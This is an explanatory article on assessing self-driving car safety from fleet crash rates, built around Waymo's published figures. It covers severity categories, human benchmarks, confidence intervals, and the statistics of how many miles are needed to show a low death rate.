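# Judging self-driving vehicles by overall crash rates, and the problem of rare scenarios

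## What a claim of "fewer crashes than human drivers" says

Self-driving vehicles are cars, vans and trucks controlled by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within its permitted conditions, with no human ready to take over. Developers commonly defend these systems with an aggregate safety claim, which compares the total rate of crashes, injuries or deaths per mile over a whole fleet with a benchmark. The benchmark is usually human drivers, and the claim is that the fleet crashes less.

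The most prominent claim in 2026 comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On its Safety Impact Data Hub, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It says its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 at the human rate.

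A claim of "fewer crashes than human drivers" has five parts: the outcome counted, the miles driven, the human benchmark, the roads and conditions driven in, and the uncertainty around the result. A different choice for any of these can change the headline percentage substantially, even if the cars drive exactly the same way.

### The miles

Waymo counts rider-only miles, which are miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle. The name is a little misleading, since many of these miles have no rider either. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, based on state data, that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles between July and September 2026 were driven with nobody in the vehicle.

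The levels of automation in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) help show why the driver's absence matters. Regulators and companies widely use this scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0, the human does everything. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both while the human watches the road and corrects mistakes. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must take over when it issues a request. A Level 4 system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, needs no such person because it can bring the car to a stable stop by itself if something breaks or conditions exceed its limits. SAE International calls this stopped state a minimal risk condition. A Level 5 system would do the same anywhere a competent human could drive, but none exists.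 SAE International uses the term "automated driving system" for Level 3 and above. The level applies to the feature in use at the moment, so a car can operate at Level 2 on one stretch of a trip and at Level 0 on the next.

Companies also test Level 4 systems with an employee at the wheel, often called a safety driver. The crash rate from those miles is little evidence of driverless safety, because it measures the software and the human together. If the safety driver takes over in time, a crash the software was about to cause doesn't happen and isn't counted. The safety driver can also add risk, because supervising a machine that rarely errs is monotonous and attention drifts.

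Supervised testing is still a large part of the industry's mileage. Companies with California permits logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, 4.192 million of them driverless, according to the California State Assembly. Mixing supervised and driverless data distorts crash rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists 89 Waymo crashes serious enough that a person would probably have called the police, 64 of them in driverless operation. Dividing all 89 by the roughly 50 million driverless miles would overstate the driverless crash rate by almost 40%.

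Outsiders cannot calculate crashes per mile for other companies. Federal rules require operators to report crashes, but not how many miles their vehicles drove or whether those miles had a human driver, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. A crash count is close to useless without mileage. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

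A mile with no driver in the car can still involve human help. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or a new path when it cannot handle a situation, while the system keeps driving. Hubbard counted 161,824 stops for this kind of help in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per thousand miles. The safety record therefore reflects both the cars and the staff who assist them.

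### The severity ladder

"Crash" covers everything from a scraped bumper to a death, and the less harmful outcomes are more frequent.

| Outcome, from least to most severe | Waymo crashes per million miles | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact, however minor | 6.0 | California, July to September 2026 (Hubbard) |
| Serious enough that a person would probably tell the police | about 1.3 | Four cities, 2021 to 2024 (calculated from IIHS) |
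| Any reported injury | 0.67 | Five areas, through June 2026 (Waymo) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | Same |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | Same |
| Death | No separate rate | Same |

The rows come from different places and years, so the differences between them are only approximate, and airbag deployment measures the force of an impact more than the harm to a person. Even so, the rate falls by a factor of about five hundred from the least severe category to serious injury. Minor crashes are common enough to yield stable statistics quickly, but those statistics mostly describe trivial events. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reported to the federal regulator, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Minor crashes also lack a good human benchmark, because people leave about half of all crashes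 unreported. There are very few recorded crashes in the most severe categories, which are what most people mean by danger.

The operator chooses which level of crash severity to display. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) rebuilt its public dashboard to emphasize the most severe outcomes rather than minor collisions. There are good reasons for that, and the company still offers data on less severe crashes for download, but the choice affects the size of the reported advantage. IIHS, counting crashes that people would normally report to the police, found a 68% reduction for Waymo, using data from earlier and fewer miles of driving.

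Two details of the counting rule matter for rare disasters. A crash is classed as "serious injury or worse" by the worst injury to anyone inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. A collision that killed six people would therefore add one to the count, the same as one that broke a cyclist's leg. Waymo also counts a crash only if something touched its own vehicle, because police records of human crashes leave out untouched vehicles too. If a robotaxi braked without cause and two cars behind it swerved into each other, the comparison would omit the crash.

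### The benchmark and the uncertainty

The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers, adjusted for place, road type and reporting, with which the automated fleet is compared. Waymo calculates its benchmark from police reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. This benchmark is an average over all drivers on those streets, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It can be used to estimate how crash rates change when robotaxi miles replace typical human miles. Whether the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person is hard to determine from crash rates, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

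A count of 3 crashes is small, so the estimate is uncertain. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance, which means a true reduction of roughly 85% to 99% if the benchmark is exactly right. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for a benchmark that is too high or for the fact that the 271.3 million miles combine many successive versions of the software, some of them long out of use. Waymo draws no separate conclusion about deaths because its fleet has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

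### The domain

Every Level 4 system has an operational design domain: the roads, places, speeds and weather in which it may drive. A crash rate means little without knowing that domain. The manufacturer sets the domain within any limits regulators impose, and may keep it narrow because the technology is not ready or for commercial reasons. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on fenced tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because their domain is so simple.

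Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a separate result. None of the five areas gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) added that the cars stay on urban roads mapped in advance. The 95% figure applies to driving in these conditions, and extending it to a Minnesota winter or a rural highway would require more evidence.

The domain also changes, sometimes abruptly. By November 2026, Waymo allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, which the department judged "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, 2026, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then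 stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had already paused freeway driving once that year, for more than two months, and resumed at the end of July.

### Rare, unfamiliar and out of bounds

Critics of aggregate claims often say that the average misses "edge cases". The phrase runs together situations that raise quite different problems.

Most drivers rarely see a child run into the road from behind a parked van, and some never do. A large fleet would encounter this far more often. Waymo equates its 270 million miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, or about 900,000 miles per lifetime. By the time its record had reached 170 million miles, the fleet was covering more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo. Something that happens to a driver once in a lifetime would therefore happen to the fleet at least four times a week. The developer can study each instance, and if the software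 handled them badly, the crash rate would show it.

Waymo itself argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars coped poorly with hazards they regularly meet, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind vehicles and drivers running red lights. The reasoning is sound for hazards that common, but it weakens as hazards get rarer. If only one driver in a hundred ever meets a certain event, the fleet should have met it about three times in 271 million miles, which is enough to learn something but hardly enough to measure a failure rate. If one driver in ten thousand meets it, the chance that it has come up even once in Waymo's record is about 3%. Yet Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the same event would occur about 350 times a year on American roads.

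An out-of-distribution scenario is one unlike those on which developers trained and tested the system, so the system's past performance is a poor guide to what it will do. Suppose a crane has toppled across an intersection and a shopkeeper is waving traffic through the forecourt of a gas station. If nothing in the training data or the tests resembles this, millions of uneventful miles offer little help in predicting the car's behavior. Such scenarios are often rare, but common ones can also be out of distribution. Trams, for example, are common in some cities but might be new to a system trained elsewhere. A rare scenario can also be familiar to the system, because a developer can simulate an event such as a child's sudden appearance thousands of times. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a scenario was out of distribution, because only the developer knows what the training and tests covered.

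A situation outside a self-driving car's permitted domain is not necessarily rare or unfamiliar. Since November 11, an ordinary, dry, half-empty California freeway has been outside the domain of Waymo's cars, which had driven on such roads for months. A car should stay out of such situations or, if conditions change during a trip, recognize the change and stop safely. But the system may fail to notice fog or heavy rain that puts the car outside its domain, and the car will then keep driving.

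Most awkward situations on the road still arise inside the domain. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 car that comes upon unannounced roadworks, cannot find a way past and asks a remote human for a path. A company can also move a hazard outside the domain. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20, 2026, detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Such a restriction can prevent accidents immediately without improving the software's ability to judge water.

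### Three questions about the average

The strength of a claim about overall crash rates depends on whether the average can be measured reliably and whether it reflects rare failures. Data on minor crashes are plentiful, but the figures for human drivers are poor. For deaths, self-driving vehicles may not have driven enough miles to establish a rate. A fleet can also build an excellent record before it meets a situation it cannot handle, and because its cars run the same software, one flaw may affect many of them together.

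Some people would accept a fleet as soon as it causes less total harm than the human driving it replaces, a standard known as positive risk balance. Others want assurance about particular hazards and victims, however low the total harm is. Waymo says the purpose of its crash comparison is not to establish what level of safety is reasonable. It makes that judgment before release through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

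## How many miles it takes to show that a crash rate is low

If a driverless fleet drives a million miles without killing anyone, we still know almost nothing about its death rate, because human drivers nearly always manage that too. On American roads, roughly one person dies for every hundred million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive before its record was good evidence. Later researchers have used the report's figures as a benchmark for their own methods.

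At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode with 55 vehicles. They had 11 crashes over those miles, two with injuries and none fatal. Kalra and Paddock used the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles, as their human benchmark.

### A record without a death

The simplest case is a fleet that never has a fatal crash. Let R be the probability that a vehicle gets through one mile without a death. If the death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles, R is 0.9999999891. The probability of getting through n miles in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ, which shrinks as the miles add up. Once it has fallen to 5%, luck is a poor explanation for a clean record. The confidence C is 1 − Rⁿ, and solving for the distance gives

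n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% confidence, that comes to 275 million miles.

Here, 95% confidence means that a fleet with a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. It is not the probability that the fleet is safe. The 95% level is a convention. The required distance rises to 422 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components.

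The Poisson distribution gives the same figure in a form that is easier to remember. It describes the probability of each count when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the average is μ events, the probability of exactly k is e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!, and the probability of none is e^(−μ). With an average of three deaths, there is a 5% chance of seeing none, 15% of seeing one, 22% of seeing two and 22% of seeing three. So a count of zero rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced three or more deaths on average. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Human drivers would have caused an average of three deaths over 275 million miles.

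The assumptions behind this calculation are only roughly true. The crash rate is not constant, because developers keep changing the software, and crashes are not fully independent, because one software fault can affect many cars at once. One crash can also kill several people, so the calculation should strictly count fatal crashes, not deaths. The miles counted also have to resemble those the fleet will drive later.

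Suppose nobody had died in any crash involving Waymo's cars over their 271.3 million driverless miles. Dividing three by that distance gives an upper limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the 2013 human rate. The fleet would need about 3.5 million more miles without a death, less than a week's driving, to bring the limit down to that rate. Even a perfect record of this length would therefore show only that the fleet's death rate was no higher than about the national average. It would not show whether the cars were twice as safe as human drivers or a hundred times as safe. To bring the upper limit down to a fifth of the human rate, the fleet would need about 1.4 billion miles without a death.

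The number of miles needed also depends on the human death rate used for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Against a rate of 1.4, 214 million miles without a death would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is lower. The human rate on the particular streets where a fleet drives differs from the national rate.

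ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking down, uses essentially the same formula to decide when a road test may stop. A fleet passes if it covers the distance without the hazardous behavior in question. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that if the behavior does occur, then depending on how severe it could be, the developer must modify the system and a new test must begin. The fleet may not simply keep driving until its average looks good again, because that would give a bad fleet extra chances to pass.

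Suppose a developer plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, but one occurs. The developer then extends the test to 435 million miles, the distance required if the plan had allowed one death from the start. A fleet as deadly as human drivers now has a 7.6% chance of passing at one distance or the other, instead of 5%. If the developer extends the test again after a second death, to 578 million miles, the chance rises to 9.4%.

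### Measuring the rate itself

An upper limit is less informative than an estimate. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive before one could state its death rate to within 20%. Random variation in a Poisson count is about the square root of the count, so a count of 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%. To get the relative error down to δ with 95% confidence, the number of deaths must reach

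x = (1.96 / δ)²

where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the average that takes in 95% of a bell curve. For δ = 0.2, x is 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to accumulate them.

Estimating the death rate this precisely takes about a hundred deaths, however many miles the fleet drives before they occur. A safer fleet therefore takes longer to measure. If the true death rate is half as high, the required distance doubles.

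RAND estimated how long these distances would take a fleet of 100 vehicles driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. That fleet would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion. A contributor to the December 2025 discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepted the mileage but asked why the fleet should have only 100 vehicles. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. RAND's mileage still holds, but its time estimates are out of date. At its actual pace of 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about 42 years to drive 8.8 billion miles.

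### Showing an improvement over human drivers

Developers usually claim that their fleet's crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. To test this, a statistician assumes that the fleet is no safer than human drivers and asks whether its record is too good to fit that assumption. The test may wrongly pass a fleet that is no safer, and the confidence level limits the chance of that. It may also fail to pass a safer fleet that has had a run of bad luck. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real improvement.

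In Kalra and Paddock's formula, H is the human rate, λ is the fleet's true rate, and the distance needed is

n = λ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ)]²

The value of z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence in a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. The value of z₂ is 0 for 50% power and 0.842 for 80%. Suppose a fleet is truly 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula gives 5 billion miles at 50% power and 11 billion at 80%. A developer that stopped at 5 billion would have an even chance of failing to show a real improvement. For a fleet only 5% safer, 80% power requires 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous."

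Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, and they need correspondingly fewer miles.

| What the miles would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
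| A true improvement of 20%, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles exceed every distance in the last two columns, so mileage is no longer the main obstacle to measuring rates of injuries and ordinary crashes. The reliability of the figures for human drivers matters more. Mileage is still an obstacle for deaths.

All these distances were calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. Kalra and Paddock point out that it isn't, and that a test allowing for this would need even more miles. They add that fewer miles would be needed if society agreed to accept a fleet that was worse than human drivers by no more than some small amount, because the test would then only have to rule out a rate above that looser limit.

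### Large improvements and small counts

A 20% improvement is modest by the standards of today's claims. If A is the improvement, so that the fleet's rate is (1 − A) times the human rate, the same formula becomes

n = [(1 − A) / A²] × (z₁ + z₂)² / H

The first bracket is 20 for a 20% improvement but about 0.31 for an 80% improvement, so the larger improvement takes 1/64 as many miles to show. This is because the gap between the fleet and human drivers is four times as wide, and the fleet's count is lower and so varies less. An 80% lower death rate should take about 177 million miles to show at 95% confidence and 80% power.

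The figure of 177 million miles cannot be right, because a fleet needs 275 million miles to pass the 95% test even if it causes no deaths. Human drivers would cause 1.9 deaths on average over 177 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 14% chance of causing none. That chance would have to be 5% or less for the fleet to pass.

The error comes from the normal approximation, which replaces the Poisson distribution with a bell curve. The curve is symmetrical and extends below zero, which does little harm when the average is 100. Here, the expected number of deaths for the safer fleet is 0.4. The actual number will be zero, one or occasionally two, and a bell curve doesn't describe that pattern. Kalra and Paddock say that the approximation requires more than 30 expected events and refer to an exact method for smaller numbers. By their formula, the expected number of deaths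 drops below 30 once the improvement exceeds about 31%, but their chart continues to much larger improvements.

An exact Poisson test avoids the problem. One decides in advance how many deaths the fleet may have and finds the distance over which a fleet at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of so few. One then calculates how likely the safer fleet is to stay within the limit. For an 80% lower death rate, the options look like this:

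- With no deaths allowed, the distance is 275 million miles and the fleet has a 55% chance of passing.
- With one death allowed, it is 435 million miles and the chance is 75%.
- With two deaths allowed, it is 578 million miles and the chance is 87%.

Achieving at least 80% power therefore takes about 578 million miles, more than three times what the approximation gives. The approximation's error is small for small improvements but grows quickly as the improvement gets larger.

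| True reduction in deaths | Miles by the RAND formula | Fleet deaths expected over that distance | Miles by an exact Poisson test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 99 | 12.9 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 6 | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 177 million | 0.4 | 578 million |
| 90% | 70 million | 0.08 | 435 million |

These calculations use the 2013 human rate, 95% confidence and at least 80% power. The widely repeated "billions of miles" are necessary if the fleet is only a little safer than human drivers. If it is 80% safer, hundreds of millions will probably be enough to show that its death rate is below the human one. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would pass 578 million around the end of 2027. Showing that the death rate is 80% below the human one would take much longer.

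Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected to early studies by RAND, the driver-assistance company Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo, which had all called for billions of miles. According to Young, they all used the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for low crash counts. Young replaced it with a near-exact Poisson method for counts from zero to ten fatal crashes. The required distance was then only millions of miles for fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China, but 1.9 billion miles for Sweden, because Swedish human drivers already have so few fatal crashes.

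The objection is correct about small counts, but it doesn't explain the gap between billions and millions of miles. RAND's 275 million miles come directly from multiplying probabilities, without a bell curve. The 11 billion miles for a 20% improvement do use that approximation, but it is fairly good with about 99 expected deaths. It is bad for large improvements, where the exact method requires more miles. Young gets shorter distances mainly by considering a fleet that has had very few fatal crashes, or none, instead of one slightly safer than human drivers. Young's method, called mid-P, also shortens the distances a little because it counts only half the probability of the observed result. With no deaths and a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it reduces RAND's 275 million miles to 211 million.

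### Waymo's three serious crashes

Small counts also make Waymo's best-known figure, a 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or worse, harder to interpret. It is based on 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The figures for individual areas on Waymo's dashboard are consistent with that count. The 89.5% reduction in Phoenix corresponds to 1 crash against 9.5 expected, and the 93.86% reduction in San Francisco corresponds to 2 against 32.6. The other three areas had no such crashes.

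The comparison is possible because this outcome is much more common than death. The human benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, about twenty times the death rate RAND used. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only 3 deaths over the distance Waymo drove.

The range of 85% to 99% for the true reduction comes from the long-run averages that could plausibly have produced 3 crashes. If the average over this distance were 8.77, the chance of seeing 3 or fewer would be only 2.5%. If it were 0.62, the chance of seeing 3 or more would also be 2.5%. These two averages are the ends of the exact 95% interval, and dividing each by 58 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the range. The bell curve would have given 3 plus or minus 3.4, an interval that begins below zero and ends at 6.4. That upper end would make the smallest plausible reduction 89% instead of 85%.

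Waymo uses the exact Poisson method for its crash rates and a related exact method for the percentages, which also allows for chance variation in the human count. That variation is negligible when the human data cover enough miles. In one of Waymo's examples, with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, the interval barely changes once the human data cover more than 100 million miles. Errors in how people count human crashes still matter at that scale.

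The dashboard lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Waymo in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the evidence is much stronger in Los Angeles than in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 10 serious crashes over Waymo's miles in Los Angeles, so a fleet no safer than they are would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of having none. In Austin, human drivers would have had about 3.6, which makes the chance about 3%. In Atlanta, they would have had about 1.9, which makes it about 15%.

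With a count this low, a few unclassified crashes could noticeably change the estimate. Waymo takes the severity of each crash from the police report, because the human data come from police reports too. If it cannot obtain the report before publication, it marks the severity as "unknown." If three such cases later turned out to be serious, the count would double to 6, the reduction would fall to about 90%, and the interval would run from 77% to 96%. The fleet would still do clearly better than the benchmark, but its expected number of serious crashes would be twice as high.

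For deaths, Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and methods in advance and makes a comparison only when a power analysis indicates that a significant result is possible. This is good practice, because a company that checked the death count every quarter and announced a result when it was favorable would give itself the same extra chances as a developer that keeps extending a failed test.

### Using what is known before the road test

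All of these methods use only the miles driven as evidence, so a fleet with a carefully checked design has to drive as far as one with no safety engineering behind it. Bayesian statistics can account for the difference. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible death rates before the road test, and updates it with the miles and deaths observed. The result is the probability that the death rate is below a chosen limit, which is what many people wrongly think ordinary "95% confidence" means. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings," although people base decisions on either.

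The prior is hard to justify, because a complete one assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and no engineer can defend so much detail. Statisticians often choose its shape for mathematical convenience. This does little harm when there is enough data to outweigh the prior, but with no deaths or only one, the chosen shape may largely determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference gets around this. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, and infinitely many complete priors fit those beliefs. The method finds the prior that gives the least confidence in the safety claim after the road test. That confidence is a guaranteed minimum if the stated beliefs are sound.

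Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's question. Their assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the cars meet an engineering goal of 0.0109 deaths per 100 million miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The assessor's only other belief is that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tires and engines sometimes fail catastrophically. The assessor assumes nothing about how the remaining 10% of probability is spread over death rates above the goal.

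If the fleet then drives without a death, the least favorable prior turns out to be very simple. It has just two possible fleets. One, with a probability of 90%, only just meets the goal. The other has a death rate barely above the human one. A worse fleet would be easier to catch, because it would probably have killed someone already, so the method puts all the doubt where clean miles take longest to remove it. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the goal and p for the limit the fleet must stay below. After n miles without a death, the odds in favor of the good fleet are

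[θ / (1 − θ)] × e^((p − ε)n)

For 95% confidence, these odds must rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles. The method needs fewer miles than RAND's if prior confidence is above about 50%, and more if it is below that.

The saving in road miles is justified only if there is good reason for the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a separate safety system with a simple job, such as stopping the car. Such a system might not need machine learning, in which case engineers could check it with conventional methods. The history of similar systems and failure-free simulation could add support. Still, 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a lot to have before the car has driven a mile on public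 roads. At 95%, the formula requires no road miles. A regulator who used the method would have to spend most of the effort on examining the prior. One safeguard is that the result can never support a death rate lower than the engineering goal, however long the fleet drives without a death, because the floor is the only belief the assessor stated about lower rates.

A single death greatly increases the number of miles needed. To support a claim of no more than 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 186 million miles if nobody dies. If one person dies, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the assessor needs 3.88 billion miles. An exact Poisson test, also with one death, would need about 1.15 billion.

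The jump occurs because the least favorable prior changes. It now puts the good fleet at the floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A fleet that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence for the bad fleet, and it takes billions of miles without another death to offset it. One death can therefore destroy confidence that comes mostly from a prior belief that the fleet is nearly perfect. The size of the jump depends on a floor that nobody can measure. If the floor were one death in 10¹² miles, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than the exact number.

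The developer might never drive those extra miles with the same system. Zhao and colleagues point out that a fatal failure might force a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete. They later extended the method to such changes. Suppose the old software has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs to drive about 19 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is no deadlier than human drivers. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car is moved to a new city.

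Whether a prior is conservative depends on the question. The least favorable prior for judging whether the death rate is below a limit may not be the least favorable for estimating the average rate to expect. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who carries a prior over from one question to the other will err on the side of optimism. Coarse records can cause a similar problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered software that monitors a car's driving decisions and steps in when one looks unsafe. The software can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a real danger, but a coarse log may show only that it failed. They found that an assessor who tries to use such a log conservatively can still make a dangerously optimistic claim.

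## How the comparison with human drivers is built

Waymo's figure for crashes with any reported injury is a useful example because it involves nearly every common adjustment. Through June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had 0.67 of these crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo's total of about 183 crashes comes from reports it files with the government, while the roughly 1,024 expected at the human rate over the same distance is an estimate based on police records, official mileage figures and two corrections.

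### The fleet's crashes

Waymo files those reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order now requires 106 companies to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated or driver-assistance system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current crash-reporting rules, in force since June 16, 2025. The operator of a driverless car has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an airbag or leaves any vehicle needing a tow. The same deadline applies if any vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, the operator reports a crash only if its car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. Earlier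 versions covered any contact that caused damage, so counts of minor crashes from before and after June 2025 are not comparable.

As currently worded, the reporting criteria don't cover every crash with an alleged injury, although Waymo says operators must report them all. For example, none of the criteria applies if another car bumps a stopped Waymo, does $500 of damage and gives the passenger a sore neck that doesn't need a hospital visit. This gap could matter because front-to-rear collisions are Waymo's most common kind of injury crash, at 88 of the 183. Waymo may well report such crashes anyway, but any it left out would lower its rate without lowering the human benchmark.

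Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked. Police databases treat parked cars as objects, so this keeps the Waymo and human crash data consistent.

### The human crashes that police never record

Human drivers have no such reporting system. The benchmark begins with police reports, and many crashes never reach the police. Some do less damage than the legal reporting threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. In others, the drivers don't report the crash. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and about 60% of crashes that only damage property.

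Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for crashes the police don't record. If the police record 68% of injury crashes, dividing their rate by 0.68 gives the full rate. The corrected benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the police-recorded rate must have been about 2.6. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

Some correction is clearly needed, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported. But 32% is a national estimate that combines police data, insurance data and a telephone survey, and Waymo concedes that the share may vary by city. The reduction would be 79% if the police in its cities missed only 20% of injury crashes, and 84% if they missed 40%. Waymo's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty.

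The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not corrected for unreported crashes, because nobody has a good estimate of how many there are. Any unreported crashes make the human rate look too low and Waymo's advantage too small.

### Reading the reports one by one

IIHS removed minor crashes from Waymo's side rather than adding missing ones to the human side. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had often filed several reports on one crash, and removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, those with a human driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also dropped two with no usable description, which left 736.

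For each crash, three researchers read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's branding on the car. They always answered "yes" if an airbag deployed, and usually "no" if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the cases where no two agreed. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups to avoid making the cars look safer than they are.

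Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes over about 50 million miles, or about 7.4 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo driverless crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
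| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is a mistake because it compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the police-reported crashes of human drivers. Anyone who divides the raw federal count by Waymo's mileage gets the same result. The 68% figure is the one IIHS published.

As a check, Teoh and colleagues searched the federal data for any mention of police involvement. They found it in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest, and concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Some people may have called the police only because the other car was a robotaxi, an effect the researchers meant to exclude, but the check still doesn't show that they overcounted.

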